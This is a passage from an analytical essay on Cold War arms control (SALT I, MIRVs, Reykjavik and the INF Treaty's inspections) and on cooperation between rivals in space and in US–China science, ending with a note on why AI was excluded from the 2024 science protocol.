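A country had to dismantle one older launcher for each new tube it added above the starting level, up to the ceiling, according to the official summary reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). The United States could replace 54 old ICBMs this way and the Soviet Union 210.

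The Soviet Union got the higher limits because it was still building, while the United States had stopped at 1,054 ICBMs in the 1960s. The United States also had far more bombers, which the agreement did not cover. A NATO paper of 1973 pointed out that the agreement also did not significantly limit missile quality, apart from a rule on silo size.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences. If one country could shoot down most incoming missiles, its rival would fear losing the power to retaliate and would build more missiles. The treaty therefore allowed each side only two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBMs. The areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, with no more than 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol, published by the United Nations, cut the two areas to one. The treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying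 defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

Each side used satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) singles out this pledge as important. The negotiators had chosen to limit missile silos, which a government could count from orbit because they take many months to dig and are hard to hide.

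Nixon had at first tried linkage, telling the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in February 1969 that arms talks would have to wait for progress on political issues, by which he mainly meant Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War. Moscow had limited influence over Hanoi, and the talks opened that November without that help. Brezhnev went ahead with the 1972 summit even though Nixon had ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours two weeks earlier.

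In December 1970 the Soviet government proposed a deal on defences alone, which would have let its missile programme continue, according to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. Washington insisted on some limit on offensive missiles at the same time, and got the Interim Agreement.

### Why multiple warheads stayed out

A multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, or MIRV, is one of several warheads on the same missile. The front section of the missile releases the warheads one at a time above the atmosphere, changing course between releases so that each falls on a different target. The United States began testing MIRVs in August 1968. They were cheap because they used existing silos, and they seemed likely to overwhelm any Soviet missile defence.

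In 1969 Gerard Smith, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American delegation, proposed freezing launchers and banning both MIRVs and missile defences, a plan called "Stop Where We Are". He warned Nixon's advisers that summer that if negotiators left some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon forbade Smith to present the proposal, and *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) traces how it failed.

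A ban on missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs) had to come before testing was complete if it was to be verified by satellite and radar. These can be used to track a test flight and detect the release of several warheads, but once a missile is in its silo, nobody can tell from outside how many it carries. The United States had flown seven MIRV tests of its Minuteman ICBM by June 1969 and planned 21 more over the following year.

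Congress wanted a ban on MIRVs, so in April 1970 the White House let its delegation offer one, on condition that inspectors could visit missile sites. Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger added the condition because they knew Moscow would refuse it. The Soviet side made an equally one-sided counteroffer, to ban producing and deploying MIRVs but allow testing. This would have stopped the Americans while Soviet engineers caught up, and satellites could not have verified it. If Kieninger is right, the White House demanded inspections to keep MIRVs out of the agreement, whereas the negotiators in 1963 had dropped the part of a test ban that needed inspectors.

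Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, later gave other reasons for the lack of a ban on MIRVs. In Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* he recalled that MIRVs were the only funded strategic offensive programme the United States had to counter the Soviet build-up, that Washington doubted Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten its own, and that Moscow had ignored American hints about a ban. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), accepts that the Soviet build-up was a major factor but gives little weight to verification. An official advisory committee had told the administration that it could monitor a ban on flight tests without inspectors. In his view, hard-liners in both capitals wanted MIRVs and made sure the two governments never negotiated seriously about them.

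The archives support Krepon's account of the American side, but they do not establish that a deal was possible. A ban on MIRV tests in 1969 would have kept the Soviet Union several years behind. William Hyland, a close aide of Kissinger's, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of SALT I, but he doubted that Nixon could have imposed a ban on the Pentagon and then persuaded Moscow to accept it.

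### The same silos, several times the warheads

Kissinger assured the Senate in June 1972 that the United States would keep its lead in warheads for the life of the agreement. That month his deputy, Alexander Haig, estimated that the missiles SALT allowed would carry about 5,900 American warheads and 3,700 Soviet ones. The Soviet figure was based on missiles without MIRVs, but the Soviet Union began to deploy MIRVs in 1974.

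If a country has *N* missiles with one warhead each and refits a share *p* of them to carry *m* warheads each, its total becomes *N* × (1 + *p*(*m* − 1)). The United States had 1,054 ICBMs and put three warheads on 550 of them, or 52 percent. That gives 1,054 × (1 + 0.52 × 2), or about 2,150 warheads, with no new silos.

Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, published missile counts from Soviet archives. They list 1,293 modern ICBMs in 1972, every one with a single warhead. Twelve years later the force looked like this:

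| Soviet ICBMs in 1984 | Missiles | Separately aimed warheads on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-36MUTTH (SS-18) | 278 | 10 | 2,780 |
| UR-100NUTTH (SS-19) | 360 | 6 | 2,160 |
| MR UR-100UTTH (SS-17) | 140 | 4 | 560 |
| Types that could strike one target each | 510 | 1 | 510 |
| Missiles without warheads, and a group mostly for relaying launch orders | 110 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,398 | 4.3 on average | 6,010 |

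The number of missiles had risen by 8 percent, and the number of warheads that could go to different targets had more than quadrupled. (The count treats 220 missiles that scattered three warheads over one target as having one each.)

Submarines and bombers added thousands more on both sides. According to Pentagon figures collected by Norris and Cochran (1997) in *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, the United States had 9,200 strategic warheads at the start of 1979 and 9,000 two years later, while the Soviet total rose from 5,000 to 7,000. The British government, counting every missile at its maximum load, told Parliament in December 1980 that the United States had about 9,000 and the Soviet Union about 8,500 (Hansard, 1980). Norris and Cochran think the Pentagon's published totals were too low for both countries.

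MIRVs also made it more tempting to strike first. An attacker who aims two warheads at every silo needs two single-warhead missiles to destroy one enemy missile. If each missile carries ten warheads, 210 missiles can put two warheads on almost every one of the 1,054 American silos. American analysts made this calculation in the late 1970s and concluded that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy 90 percent of the US land-based force with about 15 percent of its own.

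Podvig's documents suggest that the new Soviet missiles were much less of a threat to Minuteman than they appeared, although the OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, still describes them as an emerging "real threat". American intelligence believed that the improved missiles landed within 220 to 280 metres of their targets on average. Soviet tests showed 350 to 400 metres, a large difference when the target is a concrete silo, and Podvig estimates that the Soviet force barely reached the feared capability in 1991. By then, the fear had helped to justify new American missiles and, eventually, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme for a partly space-based missile shield. The issues that negotiators shelved in 1972 thus contributed to the dispute over SDI, which Gorbachev had to set aside in 1987.

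In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully, which Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) treats as the closest he came to regret. But he did not accept that SALT was to blame. In Time's *The Detente Dilemma* he argued that the lack of an agreement had put a ceiling of 360 MIRVed Soviet ICBMs, which some American officials wanted, out of reach, and that the Soviet Union had since passed 1,000, a limit Washington had thought intolerable in 1974. Kieninger, by contrast, writes that the agreement spurred the arms race. The American MIRV programme began before the talks, so SALT can hardly have caused it, but the freeze on new silos probably gave both sides more reason to put more warheads in the silos they already had.

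### One word at Reykjavik

Reagan announced SDI in March 1983. Late that year the United States began deploying medium-range missiles in Western Europe in response to the Soviet SS-20, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva talks. One of the new American missiles, the Pershing II, could reach Soviet territory in minutes. Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, compared it to a gun pressed to the temple.

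Gorbachev asked Reagan for a quick meeting, and they met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. American officials expected to prepare for a later summit and perhaps to narrow a disagreement over warhead numbers. Gorbachev arrived with an offer to halve all strategic weapons and remove medium-range missiles from Europe, without counting British and French ones. The whole offer depended on limits to SDI. Both sides would have to promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and keep tests of space-based defences inside laboratories.

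The declassified American record of the last session, the US State Department's *Cold War* (1986), records the argument almost line by line. Reagan had accepted the ten-year period. The American draft would have eliminated all ballistic missiles by the end of 1996, while the Soviet draft would have eliminated all strategic arms, including bombers. This difference looked large but disappeared within minutes, when Reagan said he would be fine with eliminating all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said that they could do that, and Secretary of State George Shultz said, "Let's do it."

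Reagan and Gorbachev could not agree on whether to confine SDI testing to the "laboratory". Reagan's text allowed whatever research, development and testing the ABM Treaty permitted, but the two governments read the treaty differently. Reagan said that work begun indoors must eventually move outdoors, that he had promised the American people to keep SDI, and that his own right wing was already attacking him. He asked Gorbachev to give way as a personal favour. Gorbachev replied that he would have understood if the favour were to buy American grain, but that people would call him a fool if he went home having allowed tests in space while cutting his own missiles. Reagan then stood up, ending the meeting.

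Every cut depended on this one point, so the leaders left without agreeing to any. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) compares the American and Soviet transcripts and finds no direct contradictions. It also includes notes of a Politburo meeting on 30 October at which Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, discussed allowing tests in the air and on ground ranges, though still not in space. Shultz declined to discuss the subject when he met Shevardnadze in Vienna days later. In *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian), Reagan concluded that the two sides had come much closer on nuclear arms, but that the Soviet insistence on a single package was "a major step backward".

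### Untying the package

In early February 1987, a group of prominent Americans, including Kissinger, visited Moscow. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, told them he was ready to negotiate on the basis of the package. They replied that the package would block any progress and that each subject should be negotiated separately. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had recently returned from internal exile, said much the same at a public forum in the city.

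On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, sent him a memorandum in favour of negotiating medium-range missiles separately from other weapons. The Politburo agreed the next day, and Gorbachev announced the decision on 28 February. An agreement on medium-range missiles no longer depended on settling the dispute over SDI, which Gorbachev kept in the talks on strategic weapons.

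The remaining disputes were about the missiles themselves, and Gorbachev mostly gave way. In April he agreed to include shorter-range missiles, among them the new Oka, whose declared range of 400 kilometres was below the treaty's eventual threshold of 500. According to Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Akhromeyev, who would have objected, was kept out of the room until the subject had changed. The Soviet army had to scrap 239 Okas, and some officers called the concession treason. Yet a Soviet document from that October put the range of a modified Oka at up to 600 kilometres and advised against telling the Americans, so Shultz had been right to press for the missile's inclusion.

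In July 1987 Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban, which covered the missiles in Soviet Asia. In August Chancellor Helmut Kohl offered to give up West Germany's own Pershing missiles once the superpowers had destroyed theirs. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December.

### Why Moscow dropped the link

Historians and participants disagree about why Gorbachev gave up in February what he had refused to give up in October.

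Some accounts stress Soviet doubts about SDI. The Soviet scientists Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev did not believe it would work, and Gorbachev's advisers had told him that decoys and extra warheads would defeat it cheaply. Savranskaya and Blanton write that his fear of the programme had faded by early 1987. But he had heard the technical argument before Reykjavik, and had told the Politburo as early as March 1986 to stop being afraid of SDI. The doubts made the decision possible, but they do not explain its timing.

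The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media links Gorbachev's arms cuts to an economy that could no longer sustain the Soviet armed forces. Economic strain explains his hurry to end the arms race as a whole better than it explains the INF Treaty, which covered missiles the Soviet Union had already paid for and now had to pay to destroy. The large savings would come from cutting strategic and conventional forces, and a quick agreement on medium-range missiles may have looked like the way to reach those cuts.

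Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, believes the programme played some part in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. In 1986, though, SDI was an obstacle to a treaty, which came after Moscow stopped insisting on limits to the programme.

In a book described by the National Security Archive (2016), Savranskaya and Blanton emphasise trust and argue that the summits taught each side about the other. At Reykjavik, the Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov rejected the American plan because it required "an exceptional level of trust". Trust had grown little by the following April, when Gorbachev told the Politburo that his talk with Shultz had been good but empty, and complained that the Americans only wanted concessions.

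Yakovlev's memorandum is the best evidence of what settled the matter. He argued mainly from American politics. Reagan had less than two years left in office, and the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales, had weakened him. If Gorbachev wanted any treaty from him, he needed to offer something Washington could accept soon. Yakovlev added that a bold proposal would soften European reactions to a Soviet nuclear test on 26 February, the first after a long pause. The memorandum was meant to persuade, so it is not a full record of anyone's motives. Still, the politics explain the timing, and the fading fear of SDI explains why the concession seemed acceptable. In the terms used earlier, *s* was the leverage over SDI that Moscow would lose by signing on missiles alone, and that leverage mattered less as SDI came to look less dangerous.

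### Inspectors at the factory gate

The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, a total of 2,692, according to the National Security Archive (2019). They destroyed the last one in May 1991. The treaty allowed each country to keep the nuclear warheads after removing them from the missiles.

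It was the first agreement between the two to require the destruction of existing weapons, and the first with extensive inspections, as Office of the Historian's *Milestones* notes. They worked in several ways:

- Each side handed over a list of its missiles, launchers and bases, and the other's inspectors visited the sites to check it.
- Inspectors watched the missiles being burned, crushed or blown up.
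- For thirteen years each side could make short-notice visits to listed sites, 20 a year at first, then 15, then 10. The inspectors named the site after they had landed, and the hosts had nine hours to get them there.
- Each side kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The Soviet plant made a permitted ICBM whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20, so the Americans needed to check what came out.

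Khrushchev had compared inspectors to a cat near the bacon. In the spring of 1987, Gorbachev's negotiators surprised the Americans by accepting inspection at "any time and place", and were ready to go further than Washington. American officials had to consider the implications of Soviet inspectors at their own defence plants, and the final text limited visits to agreed sites.

### How the treaties ended

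Limits on MIRVs came slowly. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Ford and Brezhnev agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed missiles each, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The ceiling was high enough to allow most of what both sides were planning. The resulting treaty, SALT II, never came into force. The 1991 START treaty finally limited warheads, to 6,000 for each side. Its successor, START II, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles.

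SDI never produced the shield Reagan described. The Soviet government dropped its remaining link between SDI and strategic cuts in 1989, which cleared the way for START. But some American leaders still wanted a missile defence after the programme ended. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, citing threats from terrorists and smaller hostile states. The withdrawal took effect six months later, and the next day Russia declared that START II no longer bound it. In 2025 President Trump revived the plan for interceptors in orbit, under the name Golden Dome.

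The INF Treaty ended in a dispute over the kind of missiles it banned. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, beyond the permitted range. Russia denied it and made counter-accusations. American officials also complained that China, which was never a party to the treaty, had built a large force of missiles that the United States was barred from having. The Trump administration announced in October 2018 that it would withdraw, and the treaty expired on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

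### The six questions, for SALT I and for INF

1. Is the rule precise enough to be broken? SALT I was precise about the number of launchers and vague about their contents. The two sides never agreed on what made a missile "heavy", so the Soviet Union could replace light missiles with the much larger SS-19 and deny any breach. The ABM Treaty was clear about where a country could place large radars, and in 1989 Moscow admitted that one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, broke the rule. The INF Treaty had the easiest number to enforce, zero, although both parties still had to agree on how far a missile could fly.

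2. Can each side check it without opening what the parties shelved? Yes in both cases. A satellite could count silos without revealing how many warheads lay inside, which was also the weakness of the arrangement. INF inspectors had no reason to enter an SDI laboratory.

3. Did it survive a crisis over the shelved matter? The Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, and both governments went on observing it through the quarrel about MIRVs. The INF Treaty passed a harder test when the United States left the ABM Treaty, and it lasted another seventeen years. Even before the signing, a spy scandal at the American embassy in Moscow had led the Senate to urge Shultz not to travel there in April 1987, and he went.

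4. Was there displacement? Under SALT I it was enormous. Under INF it was modest: both countries kept medium-range missiles on ships and aircraft, as the treaty allowed, but neither rebuilt the banned force elsewhere. The growth that counted most took place in China.

5. Did it lead to a further agreement? SALT I led to the 1974 protocol and then to SALT II, which the Senate never approved. START adopted and extended the INF inspections three and a half years after the Washington summit.

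6. What did the leaders' meeting add? The Moscow summit gave negotiators a deadline, and they were still settling the submarine figures while Nixon was in the city. He had told Kissinger weeks earlier that he couldn't care less about SALT, so his personal interest was evidently not required. Reykjavik added more and risked more. In two days the leaders went well past anything their officials had prepared, and Gorbachev's concessions on medium-range missiles there became the core of the INF Treaty. They also failed in public over one word, and it took four months of work in Moscow to separate the part that both of them could sign.

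## Scientific cooperation between rivals in space and in US–China research

On 24 May 1972, two days before he signed the missile agreements in Moscow, President Nixon signed a space agreement with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. It ran for five years, covered subjects such as weather and space medicine, and committed the two countries to dock an Apollo and a Soyuz spacecraft in orbit in 1975. In January 1979 President Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed an agreement on science and technology, which now runs until August 2029. Neither agreement limited weapons, so neither required counting silos or inspecting factories. The main objection to both was the risk of technology transfer, meaning that a rival could gain know-how to use in industry or war.

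### A docking ring with two matching halves

A NASA delegation flew to Moscow in October 1970 to discuss a common docking system. *The Partnership*, NASA's history of the project (Ezell and Ezell, 1978), recounts that American diplomats, defence officials and intelligence officers had all told the delegates to expect little, warning that the Soviets would talk at length and then "break our hearts".

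American and Soviet engineers wanted each country to be able to rescue the other's crews. Spacecraft of the time docked by inserting a probe on one ship into a cone on the other, so two ships with probes could not join. Caldwell Johnson of NASA and Vladimir Syromyatnikov, his Soviet counterpart, worked towards what the engineers called an androgynous design, in which both halves of the docking mechanism were alike and either ship could play the active part. This also meant that neither superpower had to supply the passive half. Jenks (2021), in *Androgynous Coupling and the Engineering of Peace*, treats the design as an attempt to bridge an ideological divide by technical means.

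Each ship carried a ring with three slanted guide plates. The active ship pushed its ring forward while the other kept its ring drawn in. As the ships met, the plates slid between one another and lined up the rings. Latches then caught, and shock absorbers took up the remaining motion. The active ring then pulled back, drawing the ships together until a set of hooks locked them.

The two teams had to agree only on the parts that touched, such as the size of the ring, the shape of the plates and the position of the latches. Each team built its own mechanism behind them, with the Americans using hydraulics to absorb shock and the Soviets using gears and brakes. Ezell and Ezell report that some of the Americans thought the Soviet version more complex than theirs but well suited to the mission. Neither side needed the other's drawings, because they could test whether the halves fitted. The engineers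 tried two-fifths-scale models, ran fourteen weeks of trials in 1973, and certified the flight design in Houston in the summer of 1974.

They handled the air supply in much the same way. Apollo crews breathed pure oxygen at about a third of normal pressure, and Soyuz crews breathed ordinary air at sea-level pressure. Redesigning either cabin would have meant opening it to the other side's engineers. NASA instead built an airlock to fit between the ships, and the Soviet team lowered the pressure in Soyuz so the crews could cross without a long wait.

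Safety questions were harder to limit to the parts where the two spacecraft connected. Three cosmonauts had died in June 1971 when their Soyuz lost cabin pressure while returning to Earth, and NASA needed to know why before it let astronauts board one. Soviet engineers explained the failure, but the Soviet Union was slower to open its launch site, which the American crew first saw in April 1975, less than three months before the flight.

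The ships docked on 17 July 1975, and the commanders, Thomas Stafford and Alexei Leonov, shook hands through the open hatch. Two days later the crews separated the ships and docked again, this time with the Soviet mechanism in the active role.

### Who learned what, and why the agreement lapsed

American critics called the Apollo–Soyuz project a giveaway. The United States had landed people on the Moon and the Soviet Union had not, so the critics thought any exchange between engineers would favour Moscow. The docking hardware gave this argument little support, since each side had designed its own. In the 1990s know-how even moved the other way, when NASA bought a Russian-built descendant of the docking system so that the space shuttle could dock with the Mir space station. But Soviet engineers had worked beside NASA for three years and probably learned a good deal about how it managed and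 tested a large project, which separate hardware could not have prevented.

The two governments renewed the agreement in 1977 and talked about docking a shuttle with a Soviet station, but the idea faded as relations worsened. In December 1981 the Polish government imposed martial law. Reagan blamed Moscow, ordered a review of exchanges with the Soviet Union, and let the space agreement run out in May 1982, although nothing in it concerned Poland.

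Some joint work continued under other arrangements. American experiments flew on a Soviet biological satellite in December 1983. The two countries had separately agreed with Canada and France to build a satellite system to detect distress signals. In September 1982, four months after the space agreement lapsed, a Soviet satellite located a light aircraft that had crashed in British Columbia, and rescuers reached the three survivors.

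Congress called for renewed space cooperation with the Soviet Union in 1984. Secretary of State George Shultz signed a new agreement in April 1987, during a visit to Moscow that the Senate had urged him not to make. It listed 16 projects, mainly coordinated research and data exchanges, but no joint flight by astronauts.

### An umbrella for US–China research

In 1978 the Carter administration saw science as an uncontroversial way to draw closer to China, and hoped a technically stronger China would counterbalance the Soviet Union. China had more to gain from the research but was in less of a hurry. *From Collaboration to Controversy* (DeMarco, 2024) explains that China's leaders made full cooperation conditional on diplomatic relations, partly because they wanted American concessions on Taiwan. This linkage lasted until the two governments announced in December 1978 that they would establish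 relations.

On 1 January 1979, Beijing sent a draft agreement closely modelled on those it had with France and West Germany. American negotiators tried to add terms on intellectual property, and the Chinese side objected, correctly, that Chinese law had no basis for them. Carter and Deng signed the general text on 31 January.

The eleven articles of the 1979 US–China science agreement, reproduced in USC US-China Institute's *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange* (1979), authorise cooperation without requiring any particular project. Article 2 names broad fields, from agriculture and health to energy and space. Article 5 leaves funding, procedures and intellectual property to separate accords between agencies. Article 10 sets up a joint commission to plan and monitor the work. The agreement lasts five years at a time, and accords made under it can remain in force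 after it ends.

Most of the bargaining therefore took place over agency-level protocols under the umbrella agreement. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has one protocol on the atmosphere with China's weather service and another on marine science and fisheries with its ocean agency, according to NOAA's *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (1979). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) estimates that there were about 30 such protocols and 40 sub-agreements by 2024.

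The negotiators shelved export controls. Article 6 of the science agreement makes all cooperation subject to each country's own laws, so Washington and its allies could keep deciding case by case which equipment China might buy. The sub-agreements on communications satellites and nuclear energy needed separate consideration under those controls. In 1981 the Reagan administration began to relax the restrictions without having to amend the science agreement. DeMarco regards keeping the controls separate from the agreement as a strength.

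### Folic acid in China

The best-documented result of US–China research concerns defects in which the spine or brain of a fetus fails to close. Doctors already had evidence that folic acid, a B vitamin, could prevent some of them. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Beijing Medical University wanted to know whether a small daily dose would work on its own. Northern China had one of the highest rates of these defects in the world, so a study there would need far fewer women than one in the United States to give a clear answer.

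From 1993 to 1995 the researchers followed about 248,000 women, of whom 130,142 had taken a 0.4-milligram pill at some time before or during pregnancy. Robert Berry and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1999.

| Region | Defects per 1,000 pregnancies, no folic acid | Defects per 1,000 pregnancies, folic acid around conception |
|---|---|---|
| North | 4.8 | 1.0 |
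| South | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The rate fell by 79 percent in the north and by about 40 percent in the south. The researchers did not assign the pills at random, so the women who took them may have differed in other ways, but it is hard to see what other difference could explain so large a fall in the north. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* credits the work with helping to prevent millions of birth defects, presumably including those prevented by the vitamin programmes that followed. It also mentions joint influenza surveillance, which has helped scientists improve the seasonal vaccine.

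### Reciprocity, data and patents

American officials foresaw most of the later complaints. At congressional hearings in 1979, members asked about lost jobs, military uses, intellectual property and the freedom of American researchers in China. Benjamin Huberman of the White House science office estimated that the United States would be the net beneficiary of China's development for 10 to 20 years, and by the end of that period China was on its way to becoming a scientific power.

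The complaint about reciprocity is partly about student numbers. The Congressional Research Service counts 124,350 Chinese graduate students in the United States in 2023 and a reported 469 American students in China. These figures reflect where students want to go as much as where they are allowed to go. The more serious complaint is that American laboratories are fairly open while Chinese archives and data have become harder to use, especially since China's Data Security Law of 2021. China has also reportedly withheld influenza strains that American vaccine makers needed, and in 2019 it cut off access to coronavirus research in Wuhan that the United States had helped to fund.

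The evidence on patents is weaker than the dispute over them suggests. US patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents in 2017 that came from projects under the agreement and that China had commercialised without American benefit. The Quincy Institute's *Bridging the Divide* reports another count, of 1,020 US patents between 2010 and early 2024 with some American government funding and at least one inventor based in China. That is about 70 a year, while the US received 518,634 patent applications in 2023. Nobody suggested that these inventors had broken American law. The count does not include the patents' commercial value, though, and a few patents can matter more than all the rest combined.

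The United States and China added an intellectual property annex to their science and technology agreement in 1991 and agreed on new intellectual property terms in 2018. They were still negotiating the new terms when the agreement expired on 26 October 2017. Three months later, a protocol published in the U.S. Department of State's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2018) revived the agreement, backdated to the day after it had expired.

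Chinese scientists also had grievances. In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to investigations of many researchers of Chinese origin. CSIS notes that the number of joint US–China publications has fallen since then, while Chinese collaboration with the European Union has kept growing.

### What the 2024 protocol changed

The agreement came up for renewal in August 2023. After two six-month extensions, it lapsed on 27 August 2024. Officials signed a protocol in Beijing on 13 December, again backdated to cover the gap. A State Department official told Reuters that current work had not stopped abruptly in the meantime (*Biden administration inks renewed science cooperation deal with China; Republicans cry foul*, 2024).

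| Subject | 1979 text | Protocol of December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Agencies, universities and other institutions | Government agencies |
| Fields | Seven named fields and any others by agreement | Basic research; no critical or emerging technologies |
| Researchers | Best efforts on entry, exit and access | The same, with a clause against detention and exit bans |
| Data | Results open to scientists worldwide unless an accord provides otherwise | An annex on transparency and reciprocity |
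| Intellectual property | Left to separate accords | Terms based on those of 2018 |
| Disputes | No procedure | A procedure, and termination if it fails |

American officials had always thought that the US–China science and technology agreement covered only their own agencies' work, while Chinese officials saw it as official support for all scientific contacts. The protocol adopts the American view. A lawyer objects in *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (China IPR, 2025) that companies and other private researchers are often more exposed than government scientists when relations worsen.

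The US–China science and technology agreement covers basic research, which seeks to understand something rather than to make a product. VOA's *US, China sign 5-year amended agreement on science and technology cooperation* gives weather, oceanography and geology as examples, along with practical work on tsunami warnings, influenza data and crop pests. The agreement excludes AI and quantum computing, among other technologies, according to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*. China's state-run *Beijing Review* also reported that AI was outside the agreement, in Lan's *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (2024).

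Denis Simon, a specialist on Chinese science policy, said in The Star's *Landmark US-China science deal's renewal hinges on personal safety, reciprocity concerns* (2024) that Washington worried during the negotiations that China might detain American scientists in a dispute over something like Taiwan. Under the new clause, neither side "should arbitrarily detain, harass, abuse, or coercively threaten or intimidate" anyone over joint work, or impose an exit ban. "Should" is a weaker promise than "shall", which international agreements normally use for obligations and which this one uses in its clause on entry and access.

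The annex gives agencies an optional way to exchange government data. It does not settle what happens to an American researcher who takes data out of China, which Chinese law may forbid.

The protocol does not require the two sides to tell each other about patents that result from joint work. China IPR also found that the English text subjects cooperation to each country's "laws and regulations", while the Chinese text uses a term for a lower grade of rule. The author fears that a Chinese ministry could use this difference to bring back, by minor decree, ownership rules that China dropped in 2019 after an American complaint at the World Trade Organization.

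Simon and Wagner (2025) describe the new dispute mechanism as binding. Its strongest penalty is ending the cooperation, which is a threat only to a government that values it. The US State Department must weigh the risks and benefits of each proposal before the White House leads a wider review.

### A signed agreement with little under it

These safeguards did not satisfy the Republicans who had opposed renewal. The day before the signing, John Moolenaar, who chaired the House committee on China, had demanded that the State Department suspend its efforts to renew the agreement. Senator Marco Rubio, another opponent, became secretary of state in January 2025, which put him in charge of the department that vets each proposal.

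The Trump administration published the text in April 2025. According to China IPR, the press reported that month that the State Department would close the office responsible for such agreements. CSIS pointed to deep cuts in American research funding and to new guidance that barred National Institutes of Health grant recipients from sharing their grants with foreign partners. It described cooperation between the two governments as highly constrained and unlikely to recover soon. In November, Simon and Wagner were still proposing ways to implement the protocol and dispel suspicion of joint research.

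There is little public evidence that US–China scientific cooperation improved in 2026. After the Beijing summit in May, six specialists assessed science and technology relations in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. They wrote about chips, investment, Taiwan and AI risk, but none mentioned the science agreement.

### Why AI fell outside

The Biden administration could renew the agreement only because it excluded critical technologies. In the terms used earlier, the exclusion brought *s* close to zero for Washington, because signing no longer affected the contest over advanced technology. It also reduced *g*, because many of the fields in which the two countries now have most to learn from each other are excluded.

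AI is one of the 18 fields on the White House's February 2024 list of critical and emerging technologies. The entry for AI includes large language models, but also methods for testing AI systems and technologies for making them safer. If officials use that list to apply the exclusion, it rules out joint work on AI safety as well as on more powerful AI. Earlier versions of the agreement allowed work on AI, and the Quincy Institute credits cooperation under the agreement with advances in language processing and computer vision.

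The boundary is also hard to maintain in the remaining fields. In 2023, members of Congress objected to agricultural research with China because software that analyses drone images for irrigation could also have military uses.

Private contacts on AI have continued without the agreement. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes twelve rounds of foundation-funded talks since 2019 between experts convened by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. The talks produced a shared glossary of AI terms, but the essay concedes that such work seldom reaches American policymakers.

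The docking ring suggests that rivals can handle a sensitive technology differently, by agreeing on the points of contact and keeping the rest closed. A common form for reporting AI accidents might work this way. But a useful report has to explain why the accident happened, as the Soviet engineers had to explain the 1971 deaths, and that explanation may reveal how a company trained its model or what the model can do.

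### The six questions, for space and for science

1. Is the rule precise enough to be broken? The docking was, since it had a date and a specification. Most of the 1979 agreement is not, because a government that does nothing under it breaks no promise. The 2024 clause on detention comes closer, though "should" and "arbitrarily" leave room for argument.

2. Can each side check it without opening what the parties shelved? Yes for the docking equipment, which either fitted or did not. In joint research, each side can see whether the data arrive. It cannot see what the other later does with the knowledge, which is what the critics worry about.

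3. Did it survive a crisis over the shelved matter? The space agreement fell to the crisis in Poland. The science agreement outlasted the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. It lapsed in 2017 and 2024 over its own terms, and both times the governments revived it.

4. Was there displacement? In February 1976, seven months after the handshake in orbit, the Soviet Union resumed testing weapons against satellites, and the United States soon began work on a new one of its own. In US–China research the rivalry has concentrated in the fields that the 2024 protocol leaves out.

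5. Did it lead to a further agreement? The space agreement had a successor in 1987, and Americans and Russians later built a space station together, though only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The science agreement produced dozens of protocols. The AI dialogue of 2026 came from the leaders' meetings instead.

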